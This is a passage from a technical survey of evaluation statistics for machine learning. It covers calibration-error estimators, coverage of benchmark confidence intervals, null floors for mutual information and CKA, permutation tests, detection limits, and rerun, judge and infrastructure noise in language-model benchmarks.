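Language model researchers have not settled on one estimator. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the monotonic sweep throughout, while *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a smoothed version of ECE with a fixed width of 0.05. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts 1,000 test items into 11 bins of equal size, on the grounds that sparse bins give unreliable estimates. Equal sizes avoid nearly empty bins but don't remove the floor. If accuracy varied across the bins as in the five-bin example, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.033. The study also considers a square-root rule, which would give 32 bins and a floor of about 0.057. It reports the same qualitative conclusions under either rule, which is reassuring about large effects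 but not about differences of a few points.

The noise floor matters much less when the true error is large. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration error of two language models on non-English questions, varying the number of bins from 10 to 25. One model's error stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% and the other's between 26.8% and 28.3%, both too large for any plausible noise floor to explain.

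A language model that states its confidence in words or numbers tends to use only a few values, which can make the ECE sensitive to where the bin boundaries fall. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most answers had one of two or three confidence values, such as 95 or 100 on a scale of 100. Moving a bin boundary past a common value shifts many answers at once. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changing from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. With so few values, an evaluator can give each its own bin and use the formula for the noise floor directly. A recovery test for such a model should also simulate confidences that cluster at a few values, since a smooth distribution would hide the problem.

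### Newer recovery tests

Chatterjee and Barber show that for any estimator of calibration error and any sample size, there is some system on which the estimator's average is far from the true value. For example, a model's accuracy might jump up and down between confidences of 0.7001 and 0.7002. If no confidence occurs twice in the data, no sample could reveal this. Success in a recovery test is therefore evidence only about systems whose accuracy varies with confidence roughly as smoothly as the test system's does.

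In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to make the test systems resemble real models as closely as possible. They started from the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers and used a separate model to learn how each one's accuracy depended on its confidence. They then treated the learned relation as the truth and drew new labels from it, three times per classifier. The median true error was only 0.012.

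The researchers compared 17 estimators. Most of those that fit a curve or a set of bins to the same data they use to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy overestimated the absolute calibration error, in 69% to 98% of draws. The researchers' own estimator, V-ECE, uses one part of the data to estimate whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence, and the other part to measure the average gap in that direction. If it gets the direction wrong, the measured gap is negative on average, which lowers the estimate. Variants of V-ECE overestimated in only 13% to 34% of draws, but the default version's typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute error and 37% of the true squared error. This tendency to underestimate matters when an evaluator uses V-ECE to check whether a model is safe to rely on.

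Low bias did not guarantee a good ranking. When Berta and colleagues ranked each dataset's eight models by absolute calibration error, the estimators that reuse the data did better than V-ECE, perhaps because they overestimated by similar amounts for models tested on the same items. Even the standard estimate with equal-sized bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy. The best estimator therefore depends on whether the evaluator needs to measure calibration error or rank models by it.

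Metrics can also be compared with one another. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 metrics for models that predict quantities and finds that they often rank the same cases differently, so the choice of metric matters. But two metrics can agree because they share a bias, so they still need to be tested against a known answer.

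Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, shows the danger of reporting bias without spread. It sorts answers by confidence and computes each answer's error, which is the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. It then multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers and averages the products. For a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If the model is overconfident in some range, neighbouring errors in that range both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. In simulations with 100 repetitions per setting, the average rankECE was consistently closer to the true squared error than the binned estimates were.

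A single rankECE estimate is much less reliable than that average. For a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences and 1,000 answers, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0058. The squared estimate with 15 bins has a floor of 0.0025, but its standard deviation is only about 0.0010. If a model's confidence is off by about five points throughout, its squared error is 0.0025. On average, the binned estimate would then be 2.5 standard deviations above its floor, while rankECE would be less than half a standard deviation above zero. An evaluator who knows the floor would therefore detect this error more reliably with bins. rankECE is better when a model is overconfident in some parts of a bin and underconfident in others, because those errors cancel in the binned estimate however much data there is.

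### Whether the error bars cover the truth

*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the error bars that evaluators put around benchmark scores. For a measured accuracy a on N questions, the standard 95% interval is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/N). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results has an approximately bell-shaped distribution. But many benchmarks for advanced models have only tens or hundreds of questions, and some have fewer than 20.

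The researchers drew 100 true accuracies evenly from between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy, which is its coverage. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The researchers repeated the simulation five times, and the standard error in coverage was about 0.1 percentage points or less, so simulation noise cannot explain the shortfall.

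Averaging coverage over all accuracies makes the interval look better than it is for strong models. With 100 questions, the standard interval's exact coverage is 94% for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, but 88% for a model with a true accuracy of 95%. If a model answers every question correctly, a(1 − a) is zero and the interval has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every accuracy compatible with the data, using the sampling error expected at each candidate accuracy instead of at the measured one. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. With 100 questions, its coverage is 97% for the model with a true accuracy of 95%. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely. Both intervals had close to the right coverage even in small samples.

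The evidence is stronger for the Wilson interval than for the Bayesian one, because the simulation drew its true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. Under that condition, a correctly computed Bayesian interval must have the right average coverage. The same applies to the simulation of grouped questions, such as several about one passage, where only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulations with distributions that did not match the assumption are more informative, and in those the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

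### Finding out how much data a comparison needs

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 70% and 73%, and an evaluator gives each a separate sample of 200 questions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the difference only about 10% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require around 3,500 questions per model. Formulas exist for a case this simple, but for other metrics the tester can simulate two systems with a known gap, run the full comparison many times, and count how often the test detects the gap. Roelofs and colleagues did this for calibration error and found that detecting a true error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

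*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to study whether a fixed budget is better spent on more items or on more ratings of each item when people disagree about the right answer, for example whether a comment is toxic. The simulator gives every item its own probabilities for the possible responses, with a spread fitted to real data. The human raters and model A draw their responses from those probabilities. Model B draws from a mixture that contains a set proportion of noise, so A is better by construction. In a matching null simulation, both models draw from the same mixture.

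They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and looked for the smallest budget at which no more than 5% of the null scores exceeded scores from the real gap. The table shows the results for two metrics at 30% noise. Accuracy compares a model's most common response with the raters' most common one. Total variation compares the full distributions of responses.

| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
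|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's account of the work, says that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. It adds that the right balance between the number of items and raters per item depends on the metric, and the table shows how strongly. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and two of those four needed 2,500 ratings. The advice to use more raters applies mainly to metrics that account for the full range of opinion.

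Even for those metrics, the designs in the table are poor templates for a real benchmark. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments, and the best design for the last row has a single tweet. The simulation can use so few items because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models tend to fail on some kinds of item and not others, and a benchmark of eight comments would miss most of those failures. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise and could not afford to check their results against newly collected ratings.

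Related simulations give quite different numbers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), from the same group, found that with 1,000 items, a comparison based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) changed the simulator to track how each rater behaves across items. For the same metric, the best number of raters per item on the chatbot safety data rose from 40 to 100. An evaluator who plans a study this way should therefore try several plausible rater models and budget for the more demanding ones.

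## Measuring what the metric reports when there is nothing to find

Many metrics, like the size of the gap between two identical models, read above zero on a null system because they cannot go below zero, so noise can only push them up. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains the excess in estimates of mutual information this way. Free parameters have a similar effect because they can fit chance patterns. A regression with five irrelevant predictors has an average R² of about 0.05 on 100 observations. The error can be much larger for a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read some property from a network's internal activations. With 100 training examples and at least as many features, a probe can almost always fit labels assigned by coin toss, so it scores 100% on those examples but would score about 50% on new ones.

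An evaluator can get the null floor from a formula, a simulated null system, or shuffled real data. Formulas are a good place to start because they take almost no compute and show what the floor depends on.

### Mutual information from a table of counts

Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 wrong answers from a language model by topic and by type of error, with ten categories of each, and wants to know whether the two are related. The usual method is to count the answers in each cell of the 10 by 10 table and put the observed proportions into the formula for mutual information. If topic and type of error are unrelated, the true value is zero, but the estimate will average about 0.04 nats.

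The excess comes from errors in estimating entropy. The *entropy* of a variable, H = −(sum of p ln p over its categories), measures how uncertain its value is, and mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). The curve −p ln p bends downwards, so random errors in the observed proportions lower the estimated entropy on average. The curve's second derivative has size 1/p, and an observed proportion has variance p(1 − p)/N. The average loss is half their product, which is (1 − p)/(2N) for one category and (k − 1)/(2N) summed over k categories.

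Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the errors in the three entropies. In a table with r rows and c columns, the row entropy is too low by (r − 1)/(2N), the column entropy by (c − 1)/(2N), and the joint entropy, which has rc categories, by (rc − 1)/(2N). The joint entropy enters with a minus sign, so the estimate of mutual information is too high by

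(rc − 1)/(2N) − (r − 1)/(2N) − (c − 1)/(2N) = (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N).

For the table of wrong answers, this is 81/2000, or 0.04 nats.

Estimates also vary around the null floor. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) gives their standard deviation under independence as √(d/2)/N, where d = (r − 1)(c − 1), which is 0.006 nats here. With enough data, 2N times the estimate follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, so 5% of 10 by 10 tables of unrelated variables would give more than about 0.051 nats.

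Steck is mainly concerned that variables with more categories look more dependent, which subtracting the average floor only partly corrects. Suppose a 10 by 10 table gives 0.050 nats and a 2 by 2 table gives 0.005, each with 1,000 items. After subtracting the floors, the larger table still appears to show about twice as much dependence, at 0.0095 nats against 0.0045. But unrelated variables would give 0.050 or more in the larger table about 7% of the time, and 0.005 or more in the smaller one only 0.2% of the time. Steck proposes ranking by √(2N × estimate) − √d, which also accounts for the spread of the estimates. This ranks the smaller table higher, at 2.2 against 1.0.

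The formula becomes inaccurate when many cells are nearly empty. With 100 items in a 10 by 10 table whose cells are equally likely, it gives a floor of 0.41 nats, while an exact calculation gives 0.48. Steck uses fewer degrees of freedom when some combinations never occur in the data, which makes sense if those combinations are impossible. But if they are missing only because the sample is small, counting just the occupied cells would lower the estimated floor in this example to about 0.22 nats, further from the exact value.

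Bâ simulates insurance data with three age classes of drivers and four classes of claim severity, where the true mutual information between age and severity is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the floor is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value. Subtracting the floor makes the estimate about right on average, but a single corrected estimate would still have a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats. Bâ recommends the corrected estimate for testing independence because it avoids false positives, but he shows that a properly calibrated test gives the same result with or without the correction, since the threshold falls by the same amount as the estimate.

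### Similarity between two networks

Researchers often use *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) to compare the internal representations of two networks. They give both networks the same N inputs and record P1 features per input from one network and P2 from the other. After subtracting each feature's average, they build an N by N table for each network. Each entry is the inner product of the features for two inputs, so it is large when the network represents those inputs similarly. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as lists of numbers, and ranges from 0 to 1.

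For unrelated random data, one might expect a score near zero. But the diagonal of each table compares every input with itself, and these entries are always positive. If the features are independent with a variance of 1, a diagonal entry is a sum of P squares and averages P. The other entries scatter around zero with a variance of P. When someone multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, the off-diagonal products average zero, but the diagonal ones add up to about N × P1 × P2. The squared entries of one table add up to about N(P² + (N + 1)P). Dividing the first sum by the square root of the product of the two tables' sums of squares gives

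CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (N + 1)/P1)(1 + (N + 1)/P2)].

The table shows the result when both networks have the same number of features.

| Inputs | 512 features each | 4,096 features each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Two wide networks compared on 100 inputs can get a similarity score of 0.98 even if they have nothing in common. For a fixed number of inputs, this noise floor rises with network width, so a researcher who compares small and large models may see scores increase with size when only the floor has changed.

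*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested this with random matrices. It compared a matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with others that had the same number of inputs and 10 to 250,000 features. Standard CKA rose with the number of features, and the formula predicts an increase from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. The score can approach 1 only if both matrices have many more features than inputs.

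Murphy and colleagues also tested two corrected measures, which stayed near zero throughout. The *modified RV coefficient* compares the tables after removing their diagonals. *Debiased CKA* replaces the sums in CKA with estimates that exclude comparisons of an input with itself. Both measures can be negative, so positive and negative errors can cancel on a null system.

### Simulating a null or shuffling the data

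A simulated null is a recovery test on a system that lacks the property being measured. The evaluator can run it before collecting real data, and can include steps that no formula covers, such as choosing the best of several settings. But the simulation contains only the structure that the evaluator puts into it.

A permutation null keeps the real data and breaks only the pairing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the procedure for any measure of similarity between representations:

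1. Compute the score with the real pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, so that each row now faces the row of a random other input, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this K times.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

Adding 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001. The average and spread of the shuffled scores are the null floor. The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the two sets of representations are unrelated, the real pairing is statistically no different from a random one.

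Two metrics can have very different floors on the same data. Gröger and colleagues also study neighbour overlap, which measures the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. For unrelated networks, it averages k/(N − 1), where N is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.01 however wide the networks are, while CKA between unrelated random data with the same number of inputs and 4,096 features on each side is 0.80.

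The null calculation has to include every choice made in the real one. Many researchers compare all layers of one network with all layers of another and report the highest score, which for two 24-layer networks is the highest of 576. If the scores on unrelated data were independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest would average about three standard deviations above their mean. Scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the excess is smaller in practice, but it still grows with depth. Gröger and colleagues therefore recompute the scores for all layer pairs after each shuffle and keep the highest. The size of this correction matters in the dispute over whether networks converge on shared representations.

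A study can use a formula and shuffling together. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* measures how much people's earlier choices influence later ones. It subtracts the formula's floor from each estimate of mutual information, then sets each participant's significance threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 shuffles.

The choice of method also depends on what "nothing to find" means for the metric. Shuffling makes two things unrelated, which is the right null for mutual information or CKA. For calibration error, the null system is a model whose confidence is exactly right. Shuffling the outcomes of the five-bin model from the previous section would make the model correct about 75% of the time at every confidence level, and its calibration error would average about 0.12, far above its null floor of 0.022. The evaluator should instead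 simulate new outcomes from the stated confidences.

### Nulls that do not match the data

Murphy and colleagues' second experiment shows why random numbers can be a poor substitute for shuffled data. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. One set of recordings used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels, and covered 720 pictures. The other used MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and covered 1,854. They computed standard CKA between the networks and the recordings in their real order, the shuffled recordings, and random numbers.

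The random numbers scored high. The primary visual cortex, V1, had 997 voxels on average, so the formula gives about 0.76 for a comparison with a layer that has far more features than there were pictures. For a face-sensitive region with 112 voxels, it gives 0.37. The real and shuffled recordings both scored lower than the random numbers. For functional MRI, the real order scored slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for MEG the two did not differ.

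The shuffled data show that most of the score for functional MRI, and all of it for MEG, does not depend on which picture the person saw. A researcher who used no null would see the scores rise from layer to layer for both methods and might conclude that the later layers resembled the brain more. If they used only the random null, they would see V1 score below the floor and conclude that it had nothing in common with the networks.

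The random null is too high because real features are correlated. Nearby voxels often respond alike, so a thousand voxels contain far fewer than a thousand independent patterns. One measure of how many there are is the *effective dimension*, (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²), where the λ are the variances along the data's principal directions. If the variance is spread equally over 50 directions, with none in the others, the effective dimension is 50. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) links the average CKA of randomly paired inputs to this number rather than to the network's width.

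Suppose a researcher compares two networks on 1,000 inputs, and each network has 4,096 features but an effective dimension of 50. Using 50 instead of 4,096 in the formula gives a shuffled floor of about 0.05, while random features of the same width would give 0.80. A score of 0.30 is then strong evidence of similarity, but the random null would make it look below chance. Matching simple statistics of the real data does not solve the problem. Murphy and colleagues gave their random numbers the mean and standard deviation of each voxel, and the results did not change because the numbers were still uncorrelated.

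The wrong null can also set the floor too low. Suppose the 1,000 wrong answers in the topic example are really 100 independent answers, each recorded ten times. The copies do not change the proportions in the table, so the correct floor is still the one for 100 items, about 0.48 nats. But an evaluator who shuffles all 1,000 rows separately will break up the copies and get a floor of about 0.04. Almost any unrelated variable would then appear strongly related. The evaluator should keep the copies together and shuffle the 100 answers. Similar problems arise with several questions about one passage, or with two recordings that both drift over time.

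The same issue affects tests of which variables help a model make predictions. In *When Features Beat Noise*, Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) add l noise variables to a dataset and check whether a real variable is more important to the model than all of them. They prove that a useless variable will pass this test with probability exactly 1/(l + 1), or one in six with five noise variables, if it is exchangeable with the noise. Shuffled copies of the variable meet this condition. The result may not hold when the noise is a different type of variable, although they say the choice of noise distribution does not affect the test's validity. For example, a decision tree can split continuous noise at hundreds of points but a yes-or-no variable at only one, so the noise is more likely to appear useful by chance.

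### What a correction does and does not remove

Debiased CKA was about zero for both the random numbers and the shuffled brain recordings. With the recordings in their real order, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and zero for MEG. It also recovered the earlier finding, obscured by standard CKA, that early visual areas are more like the networks' early layers and later areas more like their later layers. Murphy and colleagues checked two regions further by shuffling an increasing share of the pictures. In V1, where debiased CKA had found some similarity, the score fell gradually. In a scene-sensitive region where it had found none, shuffling made no difference. They do not treat the MEG result as proof of no similarity, and suggest that cleaner recordings might reveal some.

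A shuffled control is still useful with a corrected metric. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) used debiased CKA to compare a language model's activations with those of an image model on 1,024 caption-picture pairs in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. Averaging the activations over all the words the language model generated gave a higher score than using any single word. To test whether averaging raises the score by itself, they added random noise to the averaged activations 100 times. The averaged activations scored higher without the noise when the captions matched the pictures, but this advantage disappeared when the pairs were shuffled. Averaging therefore does not create similarity between unrelated data. It could still help partly by removing noise from activations that already share content with the pictures. The shuffled control can't rule this out, because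 shuffling removes the shared content too.

Debiased CKA has a bias of its own when the features, like the inputs, are only a sample. This is normal in neuroscience, where an electrode array records a few hundred of the many neurons in a brain region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the average reading is then approximately

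true CKA / √[(1 + (γ1 − 1)/Q1)(1 + (γ2 − 1)/Q2)],

where Q1 and Q2 are the numbers of recorded neurons and γ1 and γ2 are the effective dimensions of the full populations. In one of their synthetic tests, two simulated populations represent 300 dimensions in exactly the same way, so the true CKA is 1. With 200 neurons from each, the formula gives 0.40, and adding more inputs does not help.

Murphy and colleagues' null systems could not have revealed this bias, because it multiplies the true value by a constant and so vanishes when the true value is zero. Chun and colleagues found it by testing a case of perfect similarity. They then looked for it in real recordings by comparing two separate sets of electrodes from the same brain region of the same monkey. If both sets are random samples of one population, the true value is 1. Standard and debiased CKA were well below 1 and depended strongly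 on the number of electrodes, while Chun and colleagues' own estimator was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

The bias can also produce a spurious finding. Chun and colleagues compared a brain region's responses to two categories of object, where a low CKA would suggest that the region separates the categories. Debiased CKA was low even in V1, which mainly responds to simple visual patterns, whereas their estimator was near 1. Whether a study needs this second correction depends on what it is trying to estimate. Ordinary debiasing is enough for a researcher who records every feature in a network layer and wants to know only about that layer, because the features are not a sample.

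Subtracting a null floor from mutual information can also overcorrect, because the bias changes with the true value. Suppose each of the ten topics always goes with its own type of error, so only ten cells of the table can contain answers. The joint entropy then has the same downward bias as the row and column entropies. With 1,000 answers, the estimate averages 0.0045 nats below the true value of 2.30, and subtracting a floor of 0.04 makes the error ten times larger. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of brain recordings that subtracts the average of 100 shuffles, similarly found that this correction slightly underestimates high values and works better for low ones. The error after subtraction in this example is only 2% of the true value, so it rarely matters when the dependence is strong.

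### Detection thresholds

Currie's 1968 paper on detection limits distinguishes the reading that counts as a detection from the true signal that a method can reliably detect. Suppose the average of the blank is well known and its readings have a standard deviation of s, which stays the same when a signal is present. According to NIST, Currie's thresholds with 5% false alarms and 5% misses are then:

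- A reading counts as a detection if it is more than 1.645s above the average of the blank. Only 5% of blanks will exceed this.
- A method can reliably detect only true signals of at least 3.29s. Readings of such a signal centre on 3.29s above the blank, and 95% of them exceed the threshold of 1.645s.

The two numbers differ because a true signal of exactly 1.645s would exceed the threshold only half the time. An evaluator who finds nothing can therefore rule out signals above 3.29s with some confidence, but not smaller ones. If a chemist has to measure one blank alongside each sample, the blank's noise raises the thresholds to 2.33s and 4.65s. An evaluator can usually avoid this increase by simulating or shuffling thousands of times.

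In the earlier example of 200 four-option questions, guessing has a null floor of 25% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so a score above 30% counts as better than guessing. But the test reliably detects only models with a true accuracy of at least 35%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a score of 29% would be weak evidence that a model lacks that knowledge, because a model with a true accuracy of 32% would score 30% or less about a quarter of the time.

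Currie's numbers also assume normally distributed readings, which not every metric produces. For mutual information in a 2 by 2 table, most null readings are near zero and a few are much higher, so a threshold at 1.645s above the average gives nearly 7% false alarms instead of 5%. The 95th percentile of the simulated or shuffled readings is a safer threshold. The spread can also grow with the signal. For the 10 by 10 table with 1,000 items, Currie's rule gives a detection limit of about 0.021 nats of true mutual information, but allowing for the larger spread raises it to about 0.027. An evaluator with synthetic systems at graded true values can find the limit directly, as the lowest true value at which 95% of the readings exceed the threshold.

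## Measuring how much the metric moves when nothing has changed

To tell whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, an evaluator needs to know the metric's repeat floor. The size of this floor depends on which part of the evaluation the evaluator repeats.

| Source of noise | What to repeat | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Draw new questions, or estimate the effect from the marked answers | Model and settings |
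| Random decoding (the model picks each word partly by chance) | Generate new answers | Questions |
| A model acting as judge | Judge the same answers again | Questions and answers |
| Training seed (sets the initial weights and the order of the data) | Train the model again | Training data, method and questions |
| Serving infrastructure | Run at other times or on other machines | Model, questions and decoding settings |

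Repeating one step of an evaluation also adds noise from every later step. If an evaluator generates new answers and has a model judge them, decoding, serving and judging all contribute to the variation in scores.

### Questions and answers

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a particular question correctly, and p differs between questions. The variance of one marked answer then has two parts:

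total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance of p *data noise* and the average of p(1 − p) *prediction noise*. Rerunning the same questions measures only the prediction noise.

The 70% model from the first example has a standard error of 3.2 points on 200 questions. If it has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, all of this error is prediction noise, and scores from repeated runs on the same questions will have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If it instead gets the same 70% of questions right every time and always fails the rest, all of the error is data noise. Repeated runs will then give identical scores, and an evaluator who only reran the test would report a noise floor of zero. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper, which introduced a set of fewer than 100 command-line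 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

Real models are between these extremes. Wang finds that a U-shaped distribution of p, in which most questions are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, fits the data well. Under that distribution the two kinds of noise have equal variance, so each would contribute a standard error of 2.3 points for the 70% model. The balance can change with temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore made repeated runs agree more closely without making the score a more precise estimate of the model's ability.

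An evaluator can remove much of the data noise from a comparison by giving both models the same questions. The variance of the gap on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Hard questions tend to lower both models' scores, so when both answer the same questions, the covariance is positive and the gap varies less. For two identical models, the effect of question difficulty cancels completely. With separate samples of 200 questions, the gap between the copies had a standard error of 4.6 points. If data noise and prediction noise contribute equally to the variance, using the same 200 questions removes the data noise and lowers the standard error to 3.2 points. Averaging ten answers per question reduces the prediction noise, which lowers the standard error to 3.4 points with separate samples and 1.0 with the same questions.

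Some data noise remains after pairing when the models differ. In Wang's example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, typical pairs of models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The gap was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis and rose to 3.5 after averaging over five successive saved copies of each model.

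Wang also offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers every question once, the standard error of the paired difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of a single model's score. The evidence comes only from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis does not adjust for groups of related questions.

### Repeats at temperature zero

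Hosted models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable next word. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of this variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many requests arrive. A different batch size can change how the hardware rounds its sums, which occasionally changes which word is most probable and then the rest of the answer.

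In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, a study of systems that choose which model should answer each query, Lee (2026) ran 14 models twice on 294 questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Of the 4,116 results, 5.37% changed between runs. Of those, 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

Random changes typically cancel like this. If a fraction f of N answers changes between runs, independently and equally often in each direction, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(f/N). At Lee's rate of change, that is 1.4 points for one model on 294 questions and 0.4 points for all 14 models together.

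Other tests vary less. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three hosted models 150 tasks that require them to call the right functions with the right arguments. Across ten runs at temperature zero, only one task changed outcome for one model, three for another and four for the third. The difference in score between two runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points.

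Chen and colleagues also reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report that rewording produced a spread 11 to 58 times larger than rerunning did, and recommend testing more prompt variants instead of adding repeats. But these ratios compare different quantities, because the rerun figures are for the gap between two scores on 150 tasks, while the rewording figures are for the difference on a single task, which varies about √150, or 12, times as much. One reported value, 0.0517, equals √(2/749), the standard deviation when two of 750 individual outcomes change in opposite directions.

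On the same scale, the ratios are about 4.7 for the smaller Llama model, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.9 for the larger Llama model. Rewording clearly mattered more than rerunning only for the smaller Llama model. Neither figure includes data noise. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, a score of 82% on 150 tasks has a standard error of 3.1 points, several times the noise between reruns.

Scores seem to be noisier for agents that work through many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two versions of the surrounding software. Even at temperature zero, scores from single runs had standard deviations above 1.5 points. The score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a researcher reported. A small early difference may have more chances to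 alter the outcome of a longer task.

Infrastructure can also shift scores systematically. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources and found a 6-point gap between the most and least generous. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, they helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed. Two laboratories could therefore each measure a small noise floor by repeating runs on their own machines, yet get scores several points apart for the same model.

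### Models as judges

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. To isolate the noise that comes from the judge, Ayyagari saved the answers of ten models and had four judges assess them ten times at temperature zero (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026). On the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model.

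Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed on an average of 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts, and 12.5% of verdicts changed at least once in ten runs. Across the judges and both benchmarks, the average disagreement ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so the service may have returned some stored verdicts, which could have lowered these rates and caused part of the difference between judges. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a judge in a database-migration test changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.

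These changes largely cancelled out in the overall scores. Gemini ranked the same models in the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. Because every run used the same prompts, this agreement does not make the ranking reliable. Ayyagari therefore resampled the prompts 20,000 times, drawing one of the ten judge runs for each prompt, and treated two neighbouring models as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in less than 95% of the resamples.

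With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were indistinguishable, as were four of nine on AlpacaEval. Repeating the analysis with only one source of noise at a time showed where most of the uncertainty came from:

| Benchmark | Prompts vary | Judge runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

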